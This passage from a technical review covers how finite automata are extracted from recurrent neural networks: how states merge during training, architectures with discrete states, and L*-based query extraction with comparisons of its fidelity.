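When the parity automaton with H = 8 is in state "even", the "even" unit is at 1 and the "odd" unit is at 0. If the network then reads a 1, the "odd" unit receives 8 − 4 = 4 and moves to 0.982. The "even" unit receives −8 − 4 = −12 and moves to almost exactly 0.

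The next step starts from 0.982 instead of 1, and such errors could build up over many steps. If we ignore the smaller contributions, the value x that one unit passes to the next becomes 1/(1 + e^(−H(x − 1/2))). For H up to 4, repeating this takes every starting value to 0.5, so a long string erases the information about which state the network is in. For H above 4, the value settles at one of two stable points, one high and one low, which add up to 1. For H = 8 they are about 0.979 and 0.021, so the error stops growing after a few steps.

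A low value of 0.021 can still cause errors when many states lead to the same state on the same symbol, because their low values add up. In the worst case all n units contribute, and the network stays correct only if n times the low value is below about one half. With H = 8 this allows roughly two dozen states, and the limit grows exponentially with H.

Omlin and Giles encoded a random 100-state DFA in a network of 101 units and tested it on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000, with values of H up to 7. The error rate dropped steeply between H = 5 and H = 6, and the network made no mistakes above 6.3. Their worst-case analysis gave a value of 10.4, which is higher than this network needed. They also proved that the network can tolerate random values in the remaining weights if these are small enough compared with H.

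The construction proves that a smooth network can behave exactly like a finite automaton on strings of any length. As Omlin and Giles point out, it does not show that training would find such weights. Saturation does not fully explain why hidden states become discrete either, because many networks use units with no maximum value. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise.

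### How hidden states merge during training

In 2025 van Rossem and Saxe tracked how discrete states formed in a network with a single recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units as it learned parity from all strings of up to 10 symbols. They started from small random weights and used gradient descent on small batches, without momentum or weight penalties. After every pass through the data they extracted an automaton, treating two hidden vectors as one state if the distance between them was under 1 per cent of the vectors' standard deviation.

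At first the automaton had few states and random outputs, because small weights keep the hidden vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, so the network had in effect memorized the data. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state. The error then dropped on all longer strings at once, and the network gave correct answers at length 10,000, a thousand times the length of the longest training string.

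Once every transition leads to a state already in the finite set, correct answers on short strings carry over to long ones. Suppose that each state can be reached by a training string of fewer than 10 symbols. The network is right on every training string, so each state stands for either "odd" or "even". For the same reason, every transition on a 1 switches between odd and even states, and every transition on a 0 does not. The automaton therefore tracks parity on strings of any length.

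Van Rossem and Saxe use continuity to explain why hidden vectors merge even though the training loss doesn't directly reward merging. Suppose two strings u and v have nearby hidden vectors and should get the same answers on every continuation. If the network answers correctly after u but not after v, moving v's vector towards u's improves the answer after v, because nearby vectors produce similar outputs.

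To turn this into a formula, they left out the details of the network. They let the two hidden vectors move freely and treated the output after each continuation as a smooth function of the hidden vector, which they approximated as linear near the pair. Gradient descent on the squared error then has an exact solution. At the end of training, the squared distance between the two vectors is

A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

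Here B² is proportional to the average squared difference between the correct outputs for u and for v, so B is zero only if the correct outputs agree on every continuation in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus N·r·s, where N is the number of continuations in the data and s measures how steeply the outputs initially change between the two vectors. The ratio r compares how fast training moves the hidden vectors with how fast it changes the output functions.

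The final distance is zero only if B is zero and A is not positive. Training can make the predictions after u and v agree either by moving the vectors together or by flattening the output functions between them, so that the distance no longer affects the predictions. The vectors meet if A is negative, but if A is positive, the functions flatten first and the vectors remain at a squared distance of A.

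The lengths of the strings come in through the small initial weights. Let G be the average factor by which one recurrent update shrinks distances at the start of training, with G below 1. The initial squared distance is then roughly proportional to G^m, where m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. The steepness s is roughly proportional to G^n, where n is the length of the shortest continuation in the data (zero if u and v are themselves training strings). The condition for merging becomes

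C < N · G^(n−m),

where C is a constant that depends on the architecture. Van Rossem and Saxe did not calculate C, so the condition gives the direction of each effect but not the point at which merging begins.

For example, suppose G is 0.1 and the data contain all strings of up to 10 symbols, so n is 0. A string of m symbols has 2^(11−m) − 1 continuations, counting the empty one. The right-hand side is about 51,000 for m = 2 and 6.3 million for m = 5. Longer strings merge much more easily, even though they have fewer continuations in the data.

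The condition implies that two strings merge only if they agree on all continuations. This was true of all 103,460 pairs that merged in the parity network. It is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two strings with the same hidden vector get the same outputs from then on, so a network that computes parity correctly cannot merge an odd string with an even one.

The effects of string length, data and initial weights are better tests. Pairs of strings merged only when the shorter string had a certain minimum length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the scale of the initial weights, the number of states fell with more data and smaller weights, as the condition implies. Accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance (50 per cent) to 100 per cent across a sharp boundary in these settings. All of these networks had fitted their training data, so the training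 loss alone could not show which had found the rule.

The formula does not explain why the tree grows first, because in it two agreeing vectors only ever move closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the growth to hidden vectors drifting at different speeds. A longer string passes through the recurrent update more times, so a change in the weights moves its hidden vector further. Two vectors that drift at different speeds can separate before they meet. A second version of the calculation, which allows for drift, produces this pattern of separation followed by merging. In the trained network, pairs of strings that differed more in length were also more likely to separate before merging. Van Rossem and Saxe also found that the average distance between hidden vectors never fell during training, so the merging was not just a general shrinking of the space.

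The finished automaton still had far more than the two states that parity needs. Short strings do not meet the length condition for merging, and some longer pairs that should have merged did not, possibly because their vectors never came close to each other. Minimization reduces the machine to the correct two states, so the extra states are redundant. This redundancy matters when someone uses the minimized machine to describe the network's memory.

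Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour when they used tanh units, when they added a sudden jump to the output function, and when they trained on languages defined by random automata with up to seven states. All of these tasks are small, and the theory covers only pairs of nearby vectors, leaving out noise, regularization and any effect that involves the whole dataset. Van Rossem and Saxe add that an automaton may be an incomplete description of a network that handles more complex or continuous data.

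They also looked for merging in a transformer, which passes no hidden state from one symbol to the next. They trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96 and counted its distinct internal vectors during training. The hidden vectors did not clearly merge, but the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on the others, first multiplied and then merged, much like the RNN's states. This result is only suggestive because the count depended on a distance threshold. With a much larger or smaller threshold, they counted either one state or every possible state throughout training.

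### Training past perfect accuracy

A network's states can apparently keep merging after it has stopped making mistakes. Merrill and Tsilivis trained tanh networks that reached 100 per cent accuracy on strings of length 200 within one or two passes through the training data, then continued training them for about 20 more. The Tomita 6 network classified every test string correctly after both 2 and 20 passes, but after 20 they could extract the correct DFA from far fewer sample strings. Results for the other languages were similar. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging and before minimization also tended to fall with further training, though with some sudden increases.

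Merrill and Tsilivis call this implicit merging and speculate that saturation causes it, since the weights were growing. Van Rossem and Saxe instead observed merging when their network first became correct on long strings, and their network used ReLU units, which cannot saturate at a maximum. Neither study separates the effect of growing weights from that of continuity. A network with perfect accuracy may still be worth training further before extraction.

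### Building the states into the network

Designers can also force a network to use a finite set of states. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth did this in 1993 by replacing the hidden vector at each step with the nearest corner of a cube, both during and after training. This makes training difficult because a small change in the weights usually leaves every vector at the same corner, so the error stays constant until it suddenly jumps. Gradient descent needs a slope, so they had to use a more heuristic training procedure.

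Das and Mozer avoided this problem in 1993 with a softer form of rounding, described in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*. They assumed that the network has a finite set of true states and that inaccurate weights add random noise to them. Each true state i has a centre c_i, a spread σ_i and a prior probability q_i. Their system, DOLCE, uses these to calculate the probability that a hidden vector h came from each state, which is higher for states with nearby centres. It then replaces h with the average of the centres, weighted by these probabilities, and passes the result to the next step. This calculation is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the centres, spreads and priors together with the network's weights.

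As the training error falls, DOLCE narrows the spreads and the weighted average moves towards a single centre, so by the end of training the states are effectively discrete. The designer starts with more centres than the network needs, and an added penalty on the entropy of the priors removes the extra centres.

Das and Mozer trained DOLCE on 50 to 150 strings for each Tomita language and tested it on 3,000 others, half of them in the language. On average, DOLCE made fewer errors than an ordinary network, a network with rigid rounding similar to that of Zeng and colleagues, and a network whose states were clustered only after training. Das and Mozer published bar charts of the average errors over ten runs. They replaced runs that failed to fit the training data, so the comparison measures how well each method generalizes when training succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

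Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, used a similar idea in GRUs and LSTMs. The ordinary network first computes a vector u. An added component then gives each of k learned vectors, the centroids s_i, a weight proportional to e^(u·s_i/τ), and the new hidden state is the weighted average of the centroids. As the temperature τ approaches 0, nearly all the weight goes to one centroid. They proved that in this limit the network's transitions are those of a DFA, provided that it has no unbounded memory cell, so the theorem covers GRUs but not LSTMs.

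To test extraction, they trained ordinary GRUs with 100 units on the Tomita languages and kept languages 1 to 4 and 7, the ones on which the GRU fitted the training data within an hour. They then trained the regularized version with 50 centroids and τ = 1, ran it on strings, and kept the most frequent transition from each centroid on each symbol. This gave the correct minimal DFA for all five languages, and the network used only as many centroids as the minimal DFA has states. The test excluded languages 5 and 6, which require counting modulo two and three. The theorem doesn't strictly apply at τ = 1, since the hidden state is still a mixture, although on language 1 the weights were concentrated enough that the network behaved almost like a DFA.

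*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) replaces the ordinary network with a model whose hidden state is a list of probabilities, one for each automaton state. Each symbol has a matrix of transition probabilities, and reading the symbol multiplies the list by that matrix. Another list gives the probability that each state is accepting. Training starts at temperature 1 and lowers it slightly after every pass. This pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 until a DFA can replace the model with no loss of accuracy.

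DeepDFA recovered an automaton of the correct size with 100 per cent accuracy on all seven Tomita languages, in each of five runs. On random automata with 10 to 30 states, its accuracy was between 99.9 and 100 per cent. Umili and Capobianco compared it with the method of Weiss and colleagues, which extracts a DFA from an ordinary trained RNN. For 30-state automata over three symbols, that method's accuracy was 62 per cent, and the DFAs it extracted had 373 states on average. These figures come from the best five of ten runs for each method, and they measure accuracy on the true language. A low score could therefore result from a failed extraction or a badly trained RNN, so the figures are weak evidence about fidelity. DeepDFA also needs more states during training than the target automaton has. For one 20-state automaton, it worked best with at least 70 states.

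### Quantizing a network that has already learned

Koul and colleagues started from a trained network instead, because they could not train discrete networks from scratch to play Atari games well. They inserted two small autoencoders into the network, one for its hidden state and one for its summary of the screen. An autoencoder compresses a vector into a short code and then reconstructs the vector from it. Every unit of the code must be −1, 0 or 1. Rounding to these values has no useful slope, so training computes the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there.

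Koul and colleagues train the autoencoders on vectors recorded while the original network plays, with some random moves mixed in for variety. After inserting the autoencoders into the network, they can fine-tune it to match the original's action probabilities. They then treat each code that occurs during play as one state of a finite-state machine and minimize that machine.

They first tested the method on small artificial tasks with known minimal machines. In some tasks the right action depended only on the current observation, and in others the network had to count steps. The method found the exact machine in 11 of 12 settings. In the remaining setting, where both codes had only four units, the extracted machine had 50 states instead of 10 and scored 98 per cent.

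The table gives their results for the six Atari games. The ranges cover four choices of code size.

| Game | Original score | Score before fine-tuning | Final score | States before minimization | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
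| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

On Breakout and Space Invaders, the discrete network was clearly worse than the original. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed poorly. In Breakout, for example, the player must press the fire button after clearing the first board, which the discrete network never did. Equal scores on the other games don't prove that the two networks chose the same moves.

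Danesh and colleagues re-examined this approach in 2021 and argued that minimization can merge states that play different roles in the policy. They therefore began their analysis with the unminimized machine.

### Training a network so that a transducer can be read off

In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Ginn, Palmer and Hulden kept an ordinary Elman network with continuous hidden states but trained it in a way meant to make those states easy to cluster. They aligned the letters of each input word with the letters of its output, so that every input symbol had its own output. At each step, they trained the network to predict the next output from its current hidden state and the next input symbol. A transducer also determines its output from its current state and the next input symbol, so every hidden state in a training word gets direct feedback about the state it should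 represent.

Ginn, Palmer and Hulden also added a penalty on the spectral norm of the weights that update the hidden state. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and they expected smaller values to make the hidden states settle at fixed points. The penalty has to be mild, because a network whose recurrent update always brought hidden states closer together would gradually lose information about all but its recent inputs and could not track parity over long strings. They tuned the strength of the penalty and report that it made extraction more robust.

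The new training task mattered less than they had expected. On four datasets, they also trained networks to tell correct word pairs from corrupted ones, or to predict the next pair of aligned letters, and neither task was consistently better or worse than the new one. On inflection, the extracted transducers matched the hand-written ones for two of the 22 languages in the results table and did worse on the rest, though each hand-written one had taken an expert about forty hours. On historical spelling, the extracted transducers correctly normalized between 21 per cent (German) and 80 per cent (Slovene) of test words, and beat both versions of OSTIA on four of the seven languages.

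### The cost of building the states in

Umili and Capobianco write that there is no difference between their trained model, DeepDFA, and the automaton, so the automaton cannot misrepresent it. This is true because DeepDFA is a probabilistic automaton from the start. But the automaton does not show what an LSTM trained on the same strings has learned, because the LSTM may store different information and make different mistakes. A discrete design can also remove the feature someone wants to study, such as redundant states. The state-regularized GRUs used the minimum number of states on the Tomita languages, whereas the ordinary parity network of van Rossem and Saxe kept many redundant ones.

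Discreteness can also reduce performance on harder tasks. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert trained LSTMs to recognize handwritten digits from images read one pixel at a time. Their best state-regularized LSTM had an error rate of 0.8 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for the same LSTM without regularization. That version mixes the centroids, and two variants that push the network towards a single centroid had error rates of 4.1 and 6.7 per cent. State-regularized GRUs, to which the finite-state theorem does apply, had an error rate of 13.6 per cent and had not converged in the same training time. The best version has a continuous memory cell, so it is not guaranteed to be a finite automaton.

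Koul and colleagues come closest to explaining an existing network, because they build a discrete version from the original and train that version to choose the same actions. But their Breakout machine scores about half as much as the original network. To explain a network that is already in use, one has to extract the machine from that network and test it against the network's outputs.

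## Using the network as a teacher: extraction by queries and counterexamples

Query-based extraction relies on a trained network's ability to classify any string, including strings that nobody has recorded. It proposes a small automaton, looks for a string that the automaton and the network classify differently, and uses that string to correct the automaton. Dana Angluin published the underlying learning algorithm, L*, in 1987 for a setting unrelated to neural networks. Weiss and colleagues applied it to trained RNNs in 2018, to their knowledge for the first time.

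### Angluin's L* algorithm

L* learns an unknown regular language from a teacher that answers two kinds of queries. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA is correct. If it is not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string the DFA misclassifies.

The algorithm stores the answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and the entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language and 0 if it is not. Two prefixes have different rows exactly when one of the suffixes in the table separates them, in which case they must lead to different states. Each distinct row therefore becomes one state of the proposed DFA. Before building the DFA, the algorithm checks two things:

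- The table must be closed. If the algorithm extends a listed prefix by one symbol, the new row must equal the row of some listed prefix. Otherwise a transition would lead to a state that doesn't exist yet, and the algorithm adds the extended prefix to the list.
- The table must be consistent. If two listed prefixes have equal rows, their rows must still be equal after the same symbol is added to both. Otherwise a longer suffix separates the two prefixes, and the algorithm adds that suffix as a column.

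Tomita 4, the language of strings with no three 0s in a row, gives a short example. Here a stands for 0 and b for 1, to keep the symbols distinct from the table's entries.

1. The table starts with the empty string as its only prefix and its only suffix. The empty string, a and b are all in the language, so every row is the same. The first hypothesis has one state and accepts everything.
2. The teacher returns the counterexample aaa. The algorithm adds a, aa and aaa to the list of prefixes. The rows of the empty string, a and aa are all 1, and the row of aaa is 0.
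3. The empty string and aa have equal rows, but adding an a to each gives a, which is in the language, and aaa, which is not. The algorithm adds the suffix a as a column, which separates aa from the empty string.
4. The empty string and a still have equal rows. Adding an a to each gives a and aa, which now differ in the new column. The algorithm adds the suffix aa, and all four rows are different.

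| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix a | Suffix aa | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | No a at the end |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | One a at the end |
| aa | 1 | 0 | 0 | Two a's at the end |
| aaa | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead end |
| b, ab, aab | 1 | 1 | 1 | Same as empty |
| aaaa, aaab | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same as aaa |

The last two lines show that every one-symbol extension matches a listed prefix, so the table is closed. The four distinct rows give the four-state minimal DFA, including the dead end, and the teacher accepts it. The whole run takes membership queries on 19 different strings and two equivalence queries.

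Prefixes with different rows belong in different states, so a hypothesis never has more states than the minimal DFA. Each counterexample adds at least one state. L* therefore needs at most as many equivalence queries as the minimal DFA has states. *Computing Inductive Invariants of Regular Abstraction Frameworks* (2024) gives the same bound when it applies L* to the verification of transition systems. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. If the language is not regular, the table can keep growing forever.

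### Why the network answers only half of the questions

Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string, but an equivalence query covers infinitely many strings, so the network can't be run on all of them.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied ReLU RNNs that predict the next symbol and so give every string a weight. They showed that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a network and a DFA with transition probabilities give every string the same weight.

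The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given program ever stops (the halting problem). An RNN with exact arithmetic can simulate any program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its hidden values. Marzouk and de la Higuera took such a network over an alphabet with one symbol, a, and added a unit that stays at 0 until the program stops. While that unit is at 0, the network gives probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end of the string. A one-state automaton always gives these probabilities, so the two are equivalent exactly when the program never stops.

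The question becomes decidable if the strings have a maximum length, since one can try them all, but it is still EXP-hard, so the worst cases take exponential time. To compare the network with an ordinary DFA, one can treat it as accepting the strings whose weight reaches a threshold. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can always tell whether such a network and a given DFA accept any string in common. They list equivalence with a DFA as an open question, but their proof seems to settle it for these networks. The proof uses the DFA that accepts every string, so it shows that no algorithm can always tell whether the network accepts any string at all, which is the same as asking whether it is equivalent to the DFA that rejects every string.

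These results concern worst cases, and undecidability also depends on exact arithmetic. A network on a real computer has finitely many possible hidden states, though far too many to list. In practice, extraction methods answer an equivalence query by searching for a counterexample in different ways, and they accept the DFA if a limited search finds none.

### Comparing two machines to find a counterexample

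Weiss and colleagues use the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples. They keep a partition of the hidden states, starting with a single region, and build a second automaton from it, called the abstraction. To build it, they use the same search that Omlin and Giles used on their grid, where the first hidden vector to reach a region represents the whole region. If the abstraction and the DFA that L* proposes disagree on a string, running the network on that string shows which one is wrong about it.

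The comparison uses the fact that L* always proposes a minimal DFA. If the two machines accept the same language, each state of the abstraction corresponds to exactly one state of the DFA, although several states of the abstraction may correspond to the same one. The algorithm therefore explores the abstraction from its start state, follows the DFA in parallel, and notes which DFA state goes with each region. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

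- In a classification conflict, the network accepts the string read so far and the DFA rejects it, or the other way round. The string is a counterexample, and L* receives it.
- In a partitioning conflict, two strings w1 and w2 lead to the same region but to different states of the DFA. Because the DFA is minimal, some suffix s separates those two states, so the DFA classifies w1s and w2s differently, while the abstraction has to classify them alike. The algorithm runs the network on both strings. If the network and the DFA disagree on either of them, that string is a counterexample for L*. If they agree on both, the region contains hidden states that behave differently, and the algorithm splits it.

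For example, suppose that the proposed DFA is correct for Tomita 4, but the partition puts the hidden states after the empty string and after the string a in the same region. The DFA is in different states after these two strings, and the suffix aa separates them. Like the DFA, the network accepts aa and rejects aaa, so the partition is wrong.

To split a region, the algorithm trains a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two groups of points as far as possible from both. One group is the hidden vector that caused the conflict, and the other is the set of vectors that had already reached the region. The boundary can be curved. Each split turns one region into two, so the abstraction grows by one state at a time, however many units the network has. (The boundary sometimes fails to separate the new vector from all the others. It always separates at least one,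 and later conflicts can trigger further splits.)

Every counterexample is a string that the DFA and the network classify differently. Each state of the final DFA is therefore based on the network's outputs, and the DFA never has more states than it needs to recognize the language the network accepts. Clustering does not guarantee this, because a bad partition can create extra states that minimization will not remove.

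Weiss and colleagues point out that an accepted DFA is not guaranteed to match the network. The DFA and the abstraction can agree while both are wrong about the network, and this is most likely at the start, when both reflect only very short strings. They take two precautions. The first split cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which allows up to 1,024 regions. Before accepting a DFA, the algorithm also checks it against either 100 short random strings or two examples supplied in advance, one accepted and one rejected. When they removed both precautions, the algorithm accepted most first hypotheses immediately, and the extracted DFAs agreed with their networks on only 54 to 75 per cent of strings.

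### Speed and fidelity

In 2018 the method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages from two-layer GRUs with 100 units per layer, in under two seconds per language. The extended paper reports the same result for one-layer GRUs of 50 units, in under one second per language.

The harder test used 30 random minimal DFAs, with 5 or 10 states and alphabets of 3 or 5 symbols. Weiss and colleagues trained six two-layer networks on each, three GRUs and three LSTMs, with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500. They gave L* 30 seconds per extraction and, if time ran out, used the last DFA it had proposed. On the same 180 networks they also ran the grid method, with each dimension cut in two and a limit of 500 seconds, and k-means with up to 31 clusters. The table gives each method's averages for the ten-state languages. Agreement measures how closely the extracted DFA matches the network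 on its training strings. The grid method's DFAs were often incomplete, so the last column gives the share of training strings for which they had a full path.

| Network | Network's test accuracy | Queries: states | Queries: agreement | k-means: states | k-means: agreement | Grid: states | Grid: strings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 89% | 6.4 | 67% | 77,538 | 65% |
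| LSTM, 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 99% | 12.0 | 76% | 83,402 | 55% |
| LSTM, 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 11.6 | 90% | 64,720 | 12% |
| GRU, 50 | 94% | 76.2 | 93% | 12.4 | 85% | 100,417 | 51% |
| GRU, 100 | 100% | 23.3 | 100% | 10.5 | 94% | 103,488 | 58% |
| GRU, 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 10.0 | 99% | 82,378 | 12% |

The largest networks had learned their languages, and the query method returned exactly ten states for them. The smallest networks had not, and the DFAs extracted from them were much larger than the target language requires. The DFAs extracted with the grid were nearly always right on the strings they covered. This accuracy may mean little, because a grid with 2^50 cells or more can give almost every hidden vector a separate cell. K-means did about as well as the query method on GRUs trained on five-state languages but much worse on LSTMs. The paper does not explain this difference.

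Random strings alone were enough for the Tomita languages. When Weiss and colleagues answered every equivalence query with up to 1,000 random strings, L* again recovered all seven, in about ten seconds each. The hidden states become useful when the network and the DFA disagree only on rare strings. To show this, they trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses, with the letters a to z allowed anywhere in the string. A random four-symbol string from this alphabet has about a 1 in 615,000 chance of being (()).

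This language is not regular, so L* can only produce better and better approximations. The guided search found each counterexample in at most 14 seconds. The counterexamples were short, such as (()) and ((())), and nearly every one let the DFA handle one more level of nesting. In 400 seconds the DFAs reached depth 8 for both networks and agreed with them on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. With random strings, the GRU's DFA reached only depth 2 and agreed with the network on 87 per cent of the training strings, while the LSTM's reached depth 3 and agreed on 94 per cent. The third counterexample for the LSTM took almost four minutes to find and contained many irrelevant letters.

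### Perfect test scores and wrong networks

The guided search also found a string with unbalanced parentheses that the GRU accepted, although it had correctly classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings. Weiss and colleagues found such errors in many networks with perfect training and test scores.

One LSTM, trained to recognize simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted strings with no @ sign, such as "25.net". After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states that did hardly better than chance on the training set, and it never proposed another. Random strings exposed no errors in 400 seconds. K-means, with up to 100 clusters, produced a machine that rejected every string.

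Another LSTM learned a language in which the digits 1 to 5 must appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect scores on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for the language. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted aca11, which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. When the 400 seconds were over, the DFA had 118 states. It agreed with the network on the whole training set, but so did the correct automaton, because the network had made no errors there. A fidelity score on those strings would therefore have been the same for both automata, and only the counterexample distinguished them.

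Extraction from a third network, a GRU trained on simple lists of tokens in the JSON data format, produced a DFA with 441 states. The extraction correctly showed that the network was wrong, but a DFA that large is hard to read.

### How errors inflate the automaton

L* treats every answer from the network as correct, so a single wrong answer can add many states. Suppose a network computes parity correctly except on one string of 12 symbols. Each of that string's 13 prefixes, including the empty string and the full string, has a continuation on which the network's answer differs from that of the ordinary "odd" or "even" state. Each prefix therefore needs its own state in addition to those two, and the minimal DFA has 15 states instead of 2.

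Weiss and colleagues tested this on languages with ten states and ten symbols, which their smaller networks learned badly (74–79 per cent test accuracy). When they raised the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds, the average size of the extracted DFA grew from 113–141 states to 728–830, but its agreement with the networks on the training strings rose only from 77–86 to 82–90 per cent. The equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average. Nearly all the time went into membership queries to fill the observation table, and in every 1,000-second run a single update of the table took more than five minutes.

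In the same runs, the abstraction agreed with the network on only 61 to 70 per cent of strings and did not improve with time, so the method returns the last DFA from L* instead. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the abstraction does poorly because it uses only the label and the next transition of each region, while L* checks every prefix in its table against every suffix. Another possible reason is that their algorithm looks for a counterexample before it checks whether to split a region.

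The hidden states therefore influence the final DFA only through the strings that the algorithm tries, and the DFA leaves out any redundant states the network has.

The length of the counterexamples also matters. In one experiment, a GRU had learned to predict the next symbol in strings with three kinds of brackets. Weiss and colleagues treated it as an acceptor by rejecting any string that contained a symbol to which the network gave a very low probability. They then looked for counterexamples among strings generated by the network. They found the first one, which had 57 symbols, in less than a second, but L* then ran for the rest of the 400 seconds without producing a second hypothesis. When they limited the generated strings to 10 symbols, the same approach produced 23 hypotheses. Their method therefore returns the shortest counterexample available.

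### Random testing with a guarantee

The advantage of random strings over the guided search is that they come with a statistical guarantee. Angluin had already proposed a version of L* that replaces the equivalence query with random tests, and in 2018 Mayr and Yovine applied it to neural networks. Their method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues explain in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) that Mayr and Yovine also limit the number of states and the length of the strings in membership queries, because L* may never finish if the network's language is not regular.

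The guarantee has two parameters, ε for the error that the user will tolerate and δ for the risk of accepting a worse automaton. The experimenter first fixes a probability distribution over strings. Suppose that the DFA and the network disagree on more than a fraction ε of strings drawn from it. Then one random string misses the disagreement with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent strings all miss it with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The algorithm may make many equivalence queries, and each is another chance to accept a bad DFA. Allowing a risk of δ/2 for the first query, δ/4 for the second and δ/2^i for the i-th keeps the total below δ. The i-th query then needs

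m_i = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

random strings, rounded up. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 369 strings for the first query and 993 for the tenth. If all of them agree, the algorithm stops.

These numbers are small because the guarantee covers only the chosen distribution. In the parentheses example, a DFA that handles only unnested pairs disagrees with the network on a tiny share of uniformly random strings. The test would probably accept this DFA, and the guarantee would hold, even though the DFA fails on nesting, which is central to the language. Choosing a distribution with enough of the interesting strings requires some knowledge of what the network does.

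*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses random tests with the same kind of guarantee instead of searching the hidden states, so the method applies to any acceptor, not only recurrent networks. It draws random trees instead of strings because it learns tree automata, which read nested structures.

### Checking one property

Verifying a network may not require a complete automaton for it. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ask only whether every string that the network accepts is allowed by a given specification, which is itself a DFA. For a network that recognizes XML documents, for example, the specification could require every opening tag to have a matching closing tag somewhere later. This requirement is regular for a fixed set of tags, although the full language of XML documents is not.

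Their procedure runs L* and checks each hypothesis as it appears:

1. It tests whether the hypothesis accepts any string that the specification forbids. This test is exact, because both are finite automata.
2. If there is such a string, the network classifies it. If the network accepts it, the procedure has found a real violation and stops. If the network rejects it, the string is a counterexample to the hypothesis, and L* continues.
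3. If there is no such string, the procedure draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Any such string goes to L* as a counterexample. If none turns up, the procedure concludes that the property holds, up to the statistical error of the test.

The hypothesis can differ from the network. It may accept strings that the network rejects, as long as the specification allows them.

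Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this with two simpler approaches. One extracts an automaton and then checks it. The other checks the network directly against the specification on random strings, which are built one symbol at a time with a fixed probability of stopping after each. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, to choose the number of random strings. By this bound, ln(2/γ)/(2ε²) strings are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − γ. (The published algorithm has ε and γ swapped.) With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, that is about 18,400 strings. A test that stops at the first violation needs far fewer. If a fraction ε of strings violate the specification, the chance that m random strings include no violation is (1 − ε)^m, which falls below 0.05 after about 300 strings.

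They report that their procedure found misclassified strings faster than either alternative. The procedure also helps with diagnosis. If a violating string passes through a loop in the hypothesis, one can repeat the loop and see whether the network makes the same mistake each time. If it does, the original error is one of a family of errors with a common cause.

### Queries against clustering on imperfect networks

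Most of the results so far come from networks that had learned their language well. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, compared L* with clustering on a much wider range. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, second-order RNNs and a cheaper approximation of second-order RNNs called MIRNN. The languages were the seven Tomita languages and four languages of balanced brackets. There were five hidden sizes and ten random starts for each combination. They also trained a second set of networks on the Tomita languages and stopped as soon as validation accuracy passed 85 per cent. This makes 3,600 networks, the total in the abstract. (The methods section gives 3,200, which would fit two bracket languages instead of four.)

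They extracted one DFA from each network with L*, following Weiss and colleagues, and five more by clustering the hidden states with k-means and self-organizing maps. They kept whichever of those five did best on a validation set.

On the Tomita languages with ordinary training, L* and clustering were about equally accurate, but L* sometimes returned far larger machines. For language 5, which needs 4 states, the largest machine from L* had more than 200 states for three of the four network types and about 150 for MIRNN, while the clustering machines mostly had fewer than 10. According to the abstract, the machines of more than 100 states for languages 5 and 6 came from the partly trained networks. Ordinary training evidently left some networks imperfect as well. On language 6, the standard deviation of test accuracy across random starts was 16 to 26 percentage points for the LSTMs, GRUs and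 MIRNNs, and zero for the second-order networks.

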